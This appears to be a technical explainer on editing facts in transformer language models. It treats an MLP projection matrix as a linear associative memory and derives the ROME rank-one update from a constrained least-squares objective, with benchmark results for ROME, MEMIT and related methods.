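# Model editing as a constrained least-squares problem: preserving old associations and memorizing new ones in transformer weights

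## Facts, keys and values in a transformer layer

Model editing alters only a small part of a trained language model's weights to change a particular fact that the model reproduces. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model predicts the next word of a text. Editing is useful when a fact changes after training, such as when a country elects a new president, or when the model has learned a falsehood. Retraining the model to correct one fact would be far too expensive, and training it further on that fact alone tends to disturb other things it had right.

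Locate-then-edit methods first pick the weights thought to hold the fact, usually a single matrix, and then compute a replacement for that matrix using least squares, the same principle that fits a straight line through scattered points. Among all the matrices that would give the new answer for the new fact, the formula selects the one whose outputs for everything else differ least, in total squared distance, from those of the old matrix. The formula is short, but it depends on many assumptions about what a matrix inside a language model stores.

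### Facts as triples

A fact is usually written as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in the city of, Seattle). The prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" supplies the subject and relation, and the model has stored the fact if it continues with "Seattle". An edit keeps $s$ and $r$ and replaces $o$ with a new object $o^*$. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed the Space Needle's city to Paris in this way. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), is the starting point for most later work.

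The order of subject and object in the triple matters. Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with Seattle as its subject, so changing both takes two edits.

### The matrix that gets edited

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each, the hidden state $h$. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it. Attention, written $a$, brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time and adds a vector $m$. For one token at one layer,

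$$h_{\text{new}} = h + a + m, \qquad m = W_{proj}\,k, \qquad k = \sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(h + a)\big).$$

From the inside out, $\gamma$ rescales the incoming vector, the first matrix $W_{fc}$ maps it into a larger space, $\sigma$ applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and the second matrix $W_{proj}$ maps the result back to the size of the hidden state. The output of $\sigma$ is the key $k$, with dimension $d_k$. The edit changes $W_{proj}$, written $W_0$ before the edit and $\hat W$ after it. Multiplying the key by $W_0$ gives the value, $v = W_0 k$. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in much of this research, a hidden state has 1,600 entries and a key has 6,400 (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024, *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*). $W_0$ therefore has about ten million entries, less than one percent of the model's parameters.

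Attention also has "keys" and "values", which govern how much each token draws from each earlier one. They share only their names with the keys and values described here.

The terms come from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), whose *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* defines keys and values differently. In their account, each neuron of the block is a separate memory. Its key is a row of the first matrix, which responds to some pattern in the input. Its value is the matching row of the second matrix (a column of $W_{proj}$ in the notation above), which the block adds to its output in proportion to the response. For each of 160 keys from a 16-layer model, Geva and colleagues retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, for example fragments ending in "substitutes"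 or, in the upper layers, fragments on a topic such as television shows.

ROME treats the whole vector of neuron responses as a single key. The arithmetic is identical, since multiplying a matrix by a vector is the same as summing the matrix's columns weighted by the vector's entries. But the unit of storage is now a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions instead of a single neuron. Results from Geva and colleagues give some reason to prefer the larger unit. They found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and that in at least 68% of cases, the top-ranked word in the layer's output was not the top-ranked word for any single neuron's value. If a layer's contribution is a blend of hundreds of small ones, a fact is unlikely to be stored in one neuron.

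### Linear associative memory

Treating a matrix as a store of key-value pairs is an idea from 1972. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, and Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, arrived at nearly the same construction, Anderson as a model of how one group of neurons might learn to drive another. To store a pair, one multiplies each entry of the value by each entry of the key and adds the resulting grid of products to the matrix:

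$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T.$$

Multiplying the matrix by a key recalls its value. If the keys have length one and are orthogonal (at right angles, so that $k_i^T k_j = 0$ for different keys), the terms from other pairs vanish and $W k_j = v_j$ exactly. If the keys are not orthogonal, the result can also include multiples of other stored values. For example, if two keys of length one have an inner product of 0.6, multiplying by $k_1$ returns $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$. Kohonen called this crosstalk, and Anderson called it noise. Each pair is spread over the whole matrix and shares its entries with the others, which is why Anderson spoke of an interactive memory and why an edit to one pair has to take the others into account.

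A better matrix removes the crosstalk wherever that is possible. Let $K$ have the keys as its columns and $V$ the values, in the same order, so that the demand on the memory is $WK \approx V$. The matrix with the smallest total squared error is

$$W = V K^{+},$$

where $K^{+}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a generalization of the inverse to matrices that have none. When $KK^T$ is invertible, $K^{+} = K^T (KK^T)^{-1}$. Meng and colleagues cite the two papers of 1972 for the associative memory, but this solution is a year younger: Kohonen (1973), writing with Matti Ruohonen, proved that recall through $VK^+$ is perfect whenever the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and that otherwise it is the best approximation in the sense of least squares.

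The second case applies to a language model. At most $d_k$ keys (6,400 in GPT-2 XL) can be linearly independent, while the layer processes a new key for every token of every text. As a memory for all these keys, the matrix is far over capacity, so it must trade accuracy on some keys against accuracy on others, and an edit changes that trade-off.

### From image generators to language models

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) were the first to pose an edit as a constrained least-squares problem of this kind, in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. They aimed to change a rule inside an image generator, so that a network trained on photographs of churches would put trees where it used to put domes in every image. Adjusting all the weights to reproduce a few hand-altered examples, with a penalty for changes elsewhere, failed to generalize because a network with so many free parameters simply fits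 the examples. The method worked when they altered the weights of only one layer and measured both the success of the edit and any unintended changes at that layer's output instead of in the finished picture.

Under those restrictions, the layer is treated as an associative memory, and the task is to find the matrix that returns the new value exactly for the new key and, subject to that, has the least squared error on all the pairs stored before. Bau and colleagues derived the solution for a purely linear layer. A layer of an image generator contains nonlinear steps after the matrix multiplication, so they took only the direction of the change from the formula and searched for its size numerically. When they replaced domes with spires, 92% of the dome pixels changed as intended, compared with 41% when they fine-tuned all the weights, and the rest of the image changed far less. Another edit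 removed the imitation watermarks that the generator had learned from stock photographs. In a sample of 1,000 images, the unmodified model produced 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom, and the edited model produced none. In their closing discussion, they named GPT-3 as a model that people would want to rewrite.

ROME applied the method to language models two years later. The mathematics is easier there because no nonlinearity follows $W_{proj}$ before its output is added to the hidden state, so the formula gives the complete edit without a search for the size of the change. Choosing where to edit is harder. In an image generator, the user can point to the dome in the picture, but a language model has dozens of layers and a prompt of many tokens, so someone has to decide which matrix to change and which token's key the edit should apply to.

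### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues settled that with causal tracing, an experiment that runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, they recorded every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the vectors no longer identified the subject as the Space Needle. In the third run, they corrupted the input again but restored the clean hidden state at one chosen token and layer, then let the computation continue. The indirect effect of that state is the increase in the probability of the right answer from the second run to the third.

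Across more than 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, corruption lowered the average probability of the correct object from about 27% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Some of the most influential states were near the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model is about to answer there. The new finding was a second cluster in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring one hidden state, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average. The average recovery at that token peaked at 6.6 points when restoring the contributions of MLP blocks and at 1.6 points when restoring those of attention.

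The last two numbers come from restoring ten consecutive layers at a time, because restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, as the paper's appendix reports. The evidence therefore suggests that a stretch of middle layers builds up the answer together. To justify editing a single matrix, Meng and colleagues explicitly conjecture that any of the middle MLP blocks could hold any fact equally well, and they chose layer 18. Individual facts also departed from the average. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was not "Electric".

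The pattern also appears outside transformers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) repeated the experiment on a recurrent network that has neither attention nor MLP blocks. They replaced the subject with another one (Pelé for Michael Jordan), whereas Meng and colleagues had used noise, and again found strong effects at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers. Causal tracing originally led editors to change a middle-layer MLP matrix at the subject's last token, although later work has cast doubt on whether tracing identifies the best place to edit.

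### The objective

With the place fixed, the task takes a form that Gupta and colleagues named the preservation-memorization objective. They showed that ROME and its successor MEMIT, which writes many facts at once, are two versions of it. In words: change the layer's outputs for old keys as little as possible, while the new keys yield the values chosen for them. Let $K_0$ be the matrix whose columns are the keys to be preserved, in practice a large sample from ordinary text, and let $K_E$ and $V_E$ hold the keys of the new facts and their target values. Then

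$$\min_{\hat W}\; \lVert \hat W K_0 - W_0 K_0 \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W K_E = V_E.$$

The expression being minimized is the preservation term, and the constraint after it is the memorization condition. $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. For a single fact, $K_E$ has one column, the key at the last token of the subject. ROME requires the new matrix to satisfy the memorization condition exactly, as written here. MEMIT replaces this equality with a second squared error, so the edit may miss its targets slightly where matching them exactly would disturb the old associations too much.

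The formula contains no text or word probabilities, so preserving old associations means only that certain vectors inside one layer stay unchanged. The target values must encode the whole meaning of the new fact, and ROME finds them by a separate optimization before it edits the matrix.

### How researchers score an edit

Whether an edit worked is a question about the model's answers, and the field measures it by three percentages.

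- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one on the very prompt used for the edit.
- Generalization applies the same test to paraphrases of that prompt.
- Specificity uses prompts about neighboring subjects, for which the old object is and should remain correct, and counts how often the model still prefers it.

An editing method can do well on two of efficacy, generalization and specificity by giving up the third. Meng and colleagues therefore combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, $S = 3 / (1/\text{efficacy} + 1/\text{generalization} + 1/\text{specificity})$, which is low if any one of them is low. On GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, plain fine-tuning scored 100 on efficacy, 96.6 on generalization and 10.3 on specificity. Their ordinary average is 69, and their harmonic mean is 25.5.

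For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues reported these results over 7,500 edits:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The untouched model, in the first row, already gets about a fifth of the neighboring facts wrong, so a specificity of 78 is close to the best an editing method can be expected to reach. The efficacy test is lenient, since the new object only has to be more probable than the old one and need not be the model's first choice. Fifteen volunteers who compared texts from edited models also noticed differences that the percentages miss. They found ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact than those from capped fine-tuning,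 but somewhat less fluent.

The edits in the table come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built to test model editing. Each record specifies a false statement to insert, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in a city other than Paris. They chose falsehoods because a model initially gives them a low probability, so the edit has to make a real change. Earlier tests had often used answers to which the model already gave a high probability. Each record also includes two paraphrases and ten neighborhood prompts about other subjects that share the original object, such as the Louvre, which is also in Paris. Meng and colleagues expected these subjects to lie close to the edited one in the model's internal space, and a change to a linear memory is most likely to affect nearby subjects.

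The other standard dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), was originally built to train systems that extract facts from text. For *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) had crowd workers phrase each of 120 relations as questions, such as "What is x's alma mater?". They combined these with Wikipedia sentences to produce over 30 million examples. Other researchers adapted the dataset for model editing in 2021. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 records, each with a fact, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact. On this dataset, they count an answer only if it is the model's first choice.

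zsRE is a weak test of damage because the unrelated fact is drawn at random and is seldom close to the edited one. Meng and colleagues tried seven editors on it, and specificity ranged from 23.2 to 24.9, compared with 24.2 for the unedited model. Plain fine-tuning scored 23.2, although it had cut specificity almost in half on CounterFact's neighborhood prompts.

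## Measuring the change to what the layer already stores

Specificity measures damage through the model's answers to prompts after the edit, while the preservation term measures it inside the edited layer. The preservation term depends only on the old matrix, the new matrix and a set of keys, so an editor can minimize it algebraically before testing the model.

### The preservation term

The layer's output for a preserved key $k_j$ is $W_0 k_j$ before the edit and $\hat W k_j$ after it, so the difference is $\Delta k_j$. The preservation term adds up the squared lengths of these differences over all the columns of $K_0$:

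$$\lVert \hat W K_0 - W_0 K_0 \rVert_F^2 = \lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert_F^2 = \sum_j \lVert \Delta k_j \rVert^2.$$

The squared Frobenius norm of any matrix $A$ equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $AA^T$. For $A = \Delta K_0$ this gives

$$\lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta K_0 K_0^T \Delta^T) = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta C_0 \Delta^T), \qquad C_0 = K_0 K_0^T = \sum_j k_j k_j^T.$$

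$C_0$ is a symmetric matrix with $d_k$ rows, so it has $d_k$ eigenvectors $u_i$ of length one, all at right angles to each other. Multiplying an eigenvector by $C_0$ only rescales it, by a factor $\mu_i$, its eigenvalue. Substituting $C_0 = \sum_i \mu_i u_i u_i^T$ turns the preservation term into

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C_0 \Delta^T) = \sum_i \mu_i \lVert \Delta u_i \rVert^2, \qquad \mu_i = \sum_j (u_i^T k_j)^2.$$

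The eigenvalue $\mu_i$ is the energy of the preserved keys along $u_i$, meaning the sum of their squared components in that direction. Changing the matrix's response to $u_i$ by a given amount therefore disturbs the stored associations more when many preserved keys have large components along $u_i$. If no preserved key has any component along $u_i$, then $\mu_i = 0$ and the change leaves the stored associations intact.

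Dividing this term by the number of keys gives the average squared change in the layer's output. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* presents the term as a sum over stored memories, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) interprets it purely statistically. If keys follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, ROME's edit adds the least total variance to the layer's output of any edit that returns the new value. The average squared change is $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta \Sigma \Delta^T)$ for any distribution of keys with $E[kk^T] = \Sigma$, so the keys don't have to be normally distributed. But this average can be small even when the change for one key is large.

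### A rare fact

Suppose that keys have two entries, that the layer's output is a single number, and that the sample contains 100 tokens. Ninety-nine of them have the key $(1, 0)$ and belong to a common fact. One has the key $(0, 1)$ and belongs to a rare fact. Then

$$C_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 99 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = (a, b), \qquad \mathrm{tr}(\Delta C_0 \Delta^T) = 99a^2 + b^2.$$

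The output for a new fact with key $(1, 1)$ must rise by 1, so $a + b = 1$. Splitting the change evenly gives an objective value of 25. The minimum is 0.99, at $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.99$. This optimal edit moves the output for the common fact by only 0.01, but it overwrites the rare fact, moving its output by 0.99, almost as much as the intended change for the new fact.

The term weights a fact by how often its key appears in the sample and by the key's norm. In a real layer, the rare key would not be orthogonal to all the others. The term protects the rare fact to the extent that its key happens to point in directions that more common keys also use.

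The specificity score on CounterFact can't confirm or refute this because it pools rare and common neighbors. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) separates facts by frequency, but it measures how well rare facts can be edited, not how well they survive other edits. After ROME edits, accuracy on rare facts was still 16.15% lower, in relative terms, than on popular ones.

### Stored values or current outputs

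The papers that introduced ROME and MEMIT start from a slightly different quantity. They minimize $\lVert \hat W K_0 - V_0 \rVert_F^2$, where $V_0$ holds the values that training is supposed to have stored for the old keys. To get from there to a formula they need an assumption, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the MEMIT paper, state openly: pre-training has already set $W_0$ to the least-squares optimum for those pairs. An optimum of this kind satisfies the normal equations,

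$$W_0 K_0 K_0^T = V_0 K_0^T.$$

Gupta and colleagues instead minimize $\lVert \hat W K_0 - W_0 K_0 \rVert_F^2$, the squared distance between the edited layer's outputs and its current outputs on the keys $K_0$. They make no assumption about how well $W_0$ stores the old associations.

When the assumption holds, both objectives lead to the same edit. To see this, write $\hat W = W_0 + \Delta$ and expand the square:

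$$\lVert \hat W K_0 - V_0 \rVert_F^2 = \lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert_F^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta\,(W_0 K_0 K_0^T - V_0 K_0^T)^T\big) + \lVert W_0 K_0 - V_0 \rVert_F^2.$$

The bracket in the middle term is zero by the normal equations, and the last term does not contain $\Delta$, so the two objectives differ only by a constant. The same $\Delta$ therefore minimizes both, whether the new facts enter as exact constraints or as a penalty.

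If the assumption fails, the middle term stays, and minimizing the distance to $V_0$ changes the matrix to $V_0 K_0^T C_0^{-1}$ even when there is no new fact to write. An edit would then partly consist of completing the least-squares fit to the old associations, which training had left unfinished.

There is little reason to think the assumption is true. Training adjusts all the weights together to predict the next word, without setting target outputs for any single matrix. Nobody has a copy of $V_0$ to check against. If we define $V_0$ as $W_0 K_0$, the layer's present outputs, the normal equations hold trivially, but the objective is then the same as that of Gupta and colleagues, which is what editors compute in practice. That objective is more modest, since it preserves whatever the layer does now, including any output that contributes to a wrong answer.

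### Estimating $C_0$ from text

The preservation term depends on the old keys only through $C_0$, so an editor does not need to store the keys. For GPT-2 XL, $C_0$ has about 41 million entries regardless of how many keys it summarizes, while storing 44 million keys separately would require about 280 billion. A program can read text, add $kk^T$ to a running total at each token, and discard the key. For an edit with exact constraints, multiplying the whole objective by a constant does not change which weights minimize it, so the scale of $C_0$ does not matter and an average of $kk^T$ over a sample of text is enough.

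*Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the new values are exact constraints, any fixed weighting of the output directions cancels out of the solution. The edit is therefore the same whether or not the weighting reflects that some directions of the hidden state affect the next word more than others. The sample of keys is then the only information about old knowledge that enters the edit.

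For ROME, Meng and colleagues drew random articles from a snapshot of Wikipedia dated May 1, 2020, ran each through the model up to its maximum input length, and collected the key at every token. They report a sample of 100,000 key vectors, but that figure is probably the number of articles, because later counts are much larger. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, put the MEMIT sample at about 44 million vectors per layer, and Kwon and colleagues counted about 54.8 million tokens in 100,000 articles from the same snapshot.

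Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues have no access to the keys on which training relied, so they assume that keys from a random sample of Wikipedia text resemble them. This assumption is stronger than it looks. Most tokens in an article are not the last token of a subject's name, where ROME and MEMIT suppose that the layer looks facts up, so $C_0$ mainly describes the keys of ordinary running text. A fact's weight also depends on how often Wikipedia mentions it rather than on how much its loss would matter. And whatever the model learned from program code or mathematics is protected only where its keys overlap with those of encyclopedic prose.

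Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, do not use the sample. They confine changes to key directions that $W_0$ maps to zero, arguing that a direction absent from the training keys should not have affected the weights. But $W_0$ can also map a direction to zero when keys do use it. In GPT-2 XL, $W_0$ maps 6,400-entry keys to 1,600-entry outputs, so at least 4,800 independent directions give zero whether or not keys use them. If a key has a component along one of these directions, a change there still alters the layer's output.

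### When $C_0$ has an inverse

The formulas for the edit contain the inverse of $C_0$, or of $C_0$ plus a contribution from the new keys. Each $k_j k_j^T$ has rank one, so a sum of $n$ such matrices has rank at most $n$. $C_0$ is therefore invertible only if the sample contains $d_k$ linearly independent keys (6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J). With fewer, $C_0$ has a zero eigenvalue. Changing the weights along the corresponding eigenvector doesn't affect the preservation error, so the objective no longer has a single best matrix. MEMIT adds the new keys before inverting, so $d_k - 1$ preserved keys can be enough for one edit.

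Millions of tokens satisfy this condition easily, as Gupta and colleagues point out. Eskandar and colleagues note that $C_0$ may have no zero eigenvalues, which is why methods that need "unused" directions treat small eigenvalues as zero. But an invertible matrix can still have eigenvalues close to zero, and those are the ones that matter in practice. The inverse multiplies by $1/\mu_i$, so it steers the edit toward the directions about which the sample contains the least information.

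### How few keys are enough

Collecting 44 million keys per layer is slow. On one graphics processor, it took Gupta, Lu and colleagues about 36 hours for the six layers that MEMIT edits in GPT-J, and about 40 hours for Llama-2-7B. Eskandar and colleagues report about 56 hours for Llama-3-8B. Gupta, Lu and colleagues asked how much of this work is necessary. They recomputed $C_0$ from small multiples of $d_k$ keys and repeated the standard tests on CounterFact. These are their results for MEMIT when it writes one fact at a time:

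| Keys in the sample | GPT-J efficacy | GPT-J specificity | Llama-2 efficacy | Llama-2 specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 \times d_k$ | 51.3 | 50.1 | 53.9 | 51.8 |
| $2 \times d_k$ | 100.0 | 67.8 | 72.5 | 53.8 |
| $3 \times d_k$ | 100.0 | 72.7 | 90.0 | 55.4 |
| $4 \times d_k$ | 100.0 | 73.8 | 94.9 | 57.2 |
| $10 \times d_k$ | 100.0 | 74.9 | 98.7 | 67.1 |
| About 44 million | 100.0 | 80.3 | 96.6 | 60.8 |

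At the bare minimum, the edit ruins the model. Efficacy and specificity both compare the probabilities of two answers, so random guessing would score 50. Larger batches did less damage. With 1,024 facts edited at once, GPT-J kept an efficacy of 76.4, though its specificity was only 56.4.

Gupta, Lu and colleagues describe the results from twice the minimum number of tokens, about 33,000 for GPT-J, as nearly identical to those of the full computation. This is fair for batches of 16 facts or more, but it overstates the similarity for single edits, where specificity fell by more than 12 points. The loss is hard to see in the overall scores in their table, which are 86.3 for the full computation and 85.5 for the smaller one, but the harmonic mean of the three scores listed for the full computation is 90.9.

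Llama-2 needed more sampled keys. At low multiples of $d_k$, and with batches of fewer than ten facts, the matrix that MEMIT inverts was sometimes not invertible, which Gupta, Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the sampled keys were highly correlated. They solved this by adding a small regularization term. They generally recommend sampling ten times $d_k$ keys, which is still less than 0.4% of the original sample.

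A standard result in statistics accounts for much of this pattern. If the keys are independent draws from a normal distribution and the edit for one exact constraint is computed from $n$ of them, the average squared change on fresh text is about $n/(n - d_k)$ times the smallest achievable. This factor is about 1.1 when $n = 10d_k$, 2 when $n = 2d_k$, and grows without bound as $n$ approaches $d_k$. When there are barely enough keys, some eigenvalues of $C_0$ are close to zero by chance, and the edit makes very large changes in directions that the sample happened to miss but other text often uses. Neighboring tokens in an article have related keys, so a sample of real text is less informative than the same number of independent keys.

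For GPT-2 XL, ten times $d_k$ is 64,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, about the length of a short novel. A sample that small mentions a tiny fraction of the facts the model can reproduce, yet single edits computed from it scored 72.8 on specificity, against 71.1 with the full sample. The preservation term must therefore record the directions that text in general uses heavily, rather than individual facts. It protects most facts because their keys lie largely in those directions. This makes a random sample a more plausible substitute for the real training keys, but it also means that the term doesn't protect any fact individually.

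The saving may not hold under successive edits. Gupta, Lu and colleagues did not test successive edits or the model's performance on other tasks, and they list both as open questions. *AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced an editor that confines its changes to directions with almost no energy in $C_0$. In its test with successive edits, cutting the data for $K_0$ to a tenth lowered efficacy and generalization by less than 5%, but specificity fell by 11.76%.

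### Whether the sample matters at all

If 64,000 tokens can replace 44 million in GPT-2 XL, perhaps no sample is needed. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) argue that $C_0$ is redundant and replace it with the identity matrix, which reduces the preservation term to $\lVert \Delta \rVert_F^2$, the sum of squared weight changes. Their evidence comes from 200 samples in which they edited several facts about the same subject in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The keys of different subjects were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.04, so an update aligned with one subject's key barely changes the layer's output for another's.

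They also found that $C_0$ can make an edit less robust to rewording. The key for a subject shifts slightly when the prompt is a question instead of a sentence to complete (the cosine between the two keys was around 0.9), and the inverse of $C_0$ magnifies the part of that shift in low-energy directions. On average, rewording moved the edit's contribution to the output by 26.1 units with $C_0$ and by 17.4 with the identity matrix. The model lost the new answer when the contribution moved by more than about 23.3.

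The finding about rewording is a real drawback of the preservation term. The argument that the term is redundant is weaker, because it rests on the keys of subjects, whereas $C_0$ mostly describes the rest of the text, and overlaps that are negligible for one edit can add up over thousands. In the example with two facts, replacing $C_0$ with the identity splits the change evenly, so the rare fact's output moves by 0.5 instead of 0.99, but the common fact's output also moves by 0.5 instead of 0.01.

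Kwon and colleagues tested the opposite view, that the contents of the sample matter a great deal. They used MEMIT to write 2,000 facts in one batch into OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a model whose training data are public. With $C_0$ from Wikipedia, the edited model solved 35.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. With $C_0$ from the model's own mixture of training data, it solved 48.5%, but generalization dropped from 44.3% to 38.6%. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 14.0% to 23.8%, but this is less convincing because a different copy of Wikipedia gave 23.2% and the test has only 164 problems.

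Most developers do not publish their training data, and later instruction tuning changes which keys a model produces. Kwon and colleagues therefore sampled keys from 100,000 texts generated by the model itself, each starting from one random token. They made 20,000 edits to Qwen3-8B in a single batch with AlphaEdit. After the edits, the model solved 79.9% of GSM8K when $C_0$ came from its own texts and 10.9% when it came from Wikipedia. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found a benefit from matching the sample to the kind of text the model processes. It studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Collecting keys from partly masked text instead of clean text made edits to these models carry over to paraphrases 2.6 percentage points more often.

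In Qwen3-8B, the Wikipedia sample protected the kind of knowledge Wikipedia contains. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed near their original level, while scores on mathematics and programming collapsed. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts, which measure specificity, also test encyclopedic knowledge, so someone who checked only specificity could have missed most of the damage.

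## Writing new facts as exact constraints

The preservation term alone is smallest when the matrix does not change, so the memorization condition forces the change. ROME imposes this condition exactly, and a few lines of algebra then give a formula for the best matrix.

### The update for one fact

Let $k$ be the new key and $v$ its target value. The old matrix returns $W_0 k$, so the edit has to supply the difference, the residual $r = v - W_0 k$. (From here on, $r$ is this residual and no longer the relation in a triple. Likewise, $s$ will be a number, not a subject.) The task is to find

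$$\min_{\Delta}\ \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C_0 \Delta^T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta k = r.$$

The trace is the preservation term, or the damage for short. The factor of one half cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating and does not change which $\Delta$ is best. $C_0$ must be invertible, which it is for any sample of the usual size.

The constraint contains one equation for each entry of the output, 1,600 of them in GPT-2 XL. The method of Lagrange multipliers assigns a number to each equation, multiplies the equation's error by it, and subtracts the results from the objective. With the multipliers collected in a vector $\Lambda$, this gives the Lagrangian

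$$L(\Delta, \Lambda) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C_0 \Delta^T) - \Lambda^T(\Delta k - r),$$

whose gradient with respect to $\Delta$ must be zero at the constrained minimum.

A Lagrangian has to be a single number, but some published derivations leave out the trace needed to make it one. Meng and colleagues expand the squared norm into products such as $\tfrac12(\hat W K)(\hat W K)^T$, which is a square matrix, and then subtract a number from it. Gupta and colleagues do the same in their derivation for many facts. Both still take the derivative that the correct expression would give, so their final formulas are right. Kwon and colleagues write out the traces.

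To find the gradient, add a small matrix $Z$ to $\Delta$ and keep only the terms that are linear in $Z$. Since $C_0$ is symmetric, the Lagrangian changes by

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C_0 Z^T) - \Lambda^T Z k = \mathrm{tr}\big((\Delta C_0 - \Lambda k^T)\,Z^T\big).$$

This is zero for every possible $Z$ only if the inner bracket is zero:

$$\Delta C_0 = \Lambda k^T.$$

Multiplying from the right by $C_0^{-1}$ gives the form of the update,

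$$\Delta = \Lambda k^T C_0^{-1} = \Lambda\,(C_0^{-1}k)^T.$$

The multipliers are still unknown, but the constraint determines them. Inserting this $\Delta$ into $\Delta k = r$ gives $\Lambda\,(k^T C_0^{-1} k) = r$. The bracket is a single positive number, the leverage $s$ of the key. Therefore

$$\Lambda = \frac{r}{s}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{r\,k^T C_0^{-1}}{s}, \qquad s = k^T C_0^{-1} k.$$

This is the ROME update. The condition $\Delta C_0 = \Lambda k^T$ is equivalent to $\hat W C_0 = W_0 C_0 + \Lambda k^T$, which shows how ROME relates to Kohonen's 1972 memories. The matrix $W_0 C_0$ is the sum of the old outputs multiplied by their keys, $\sum_j (W_0 k_j) k_j^T$, which Kohonen would have used as the memory for those pairs. ROME adds one more product of a column and a key, $\Lambda k^T$, as Kohonen did to store a new pair. Multiplying by $C_0^{-1}$ then corrects for the overlaps between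 keys.

### Why the minimum is unique

A zero gradient alone does not prove that the update is a minimum. Kwon and colleagues give a short proof by comparing it with every alternative. Any other update that satisfies the constraint can be written as $\Delta + Z$ with $Zk = 0$, and its damage is

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C_0 \Delta^T) + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C_0 Z^T) + \mathrm{tr}(Z C_0 Z^T).$$

Since $\Delta C_0 = \Lambda k^T$, the middle term equals $2\Lambda^T Z k$, which is zero. The last term is positive unless $Z = 0$, because an invertible $C_0$ has only positive eigenvalues. ROME's update is therefore the only minimum. Choosing a different matrix adds as much damage as the difference $Z$ would do on its own.

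### A change of rank one

The update is a column, $r/s$, multiplied by a row, $(C_0^{-1}k)^T$, so it has rank one and every row of $\Delta$ is a multiple of the same vector. This is because each row of $\Delta$ solves its own least-squares problem, and these problems share the key and $C_0$ and differ only in the amount $r_i$ by which the output entry must change. Bau and colleagues had already pointed out that the direction $C_0^{-1}k$ depends only on the key and the overall statistics, while the target value affects only $\Lambda$. In GPT-2 XL the update changes about ten million weights, but 8,000 numbers are enough to specify it.

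For any other key $x$, the edit changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta x = \frac{k^T C_0^{-1} x}{s}\; r.$$

An edit therefore adds a multiple of one fixed vector, $r$, to the output for every token in every text. The multiple is 1 for the edited key and depends, for other keys, on their overlap with $k$ after $C_0^{-1}$ downweights the directions common to all text. If adding $r$ makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, other landmarks whose keys overlap with the Space Needle's receive a smaller multiple of $r$. When an edit breaks a neighboring fact, the model is thus likely to give the new object as its answer, which is the kind of error that the specificity score counts.

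The rank also makes an edit easy to notice for anyone who can compare the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one property to help identify which layer ROME has edited. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) multiplied weight changes by $C_0$ to recover the directions of the edited keys. They also picked the edited subjects out of a list of candidates, with a recall above 99% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

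### Damage and leverage

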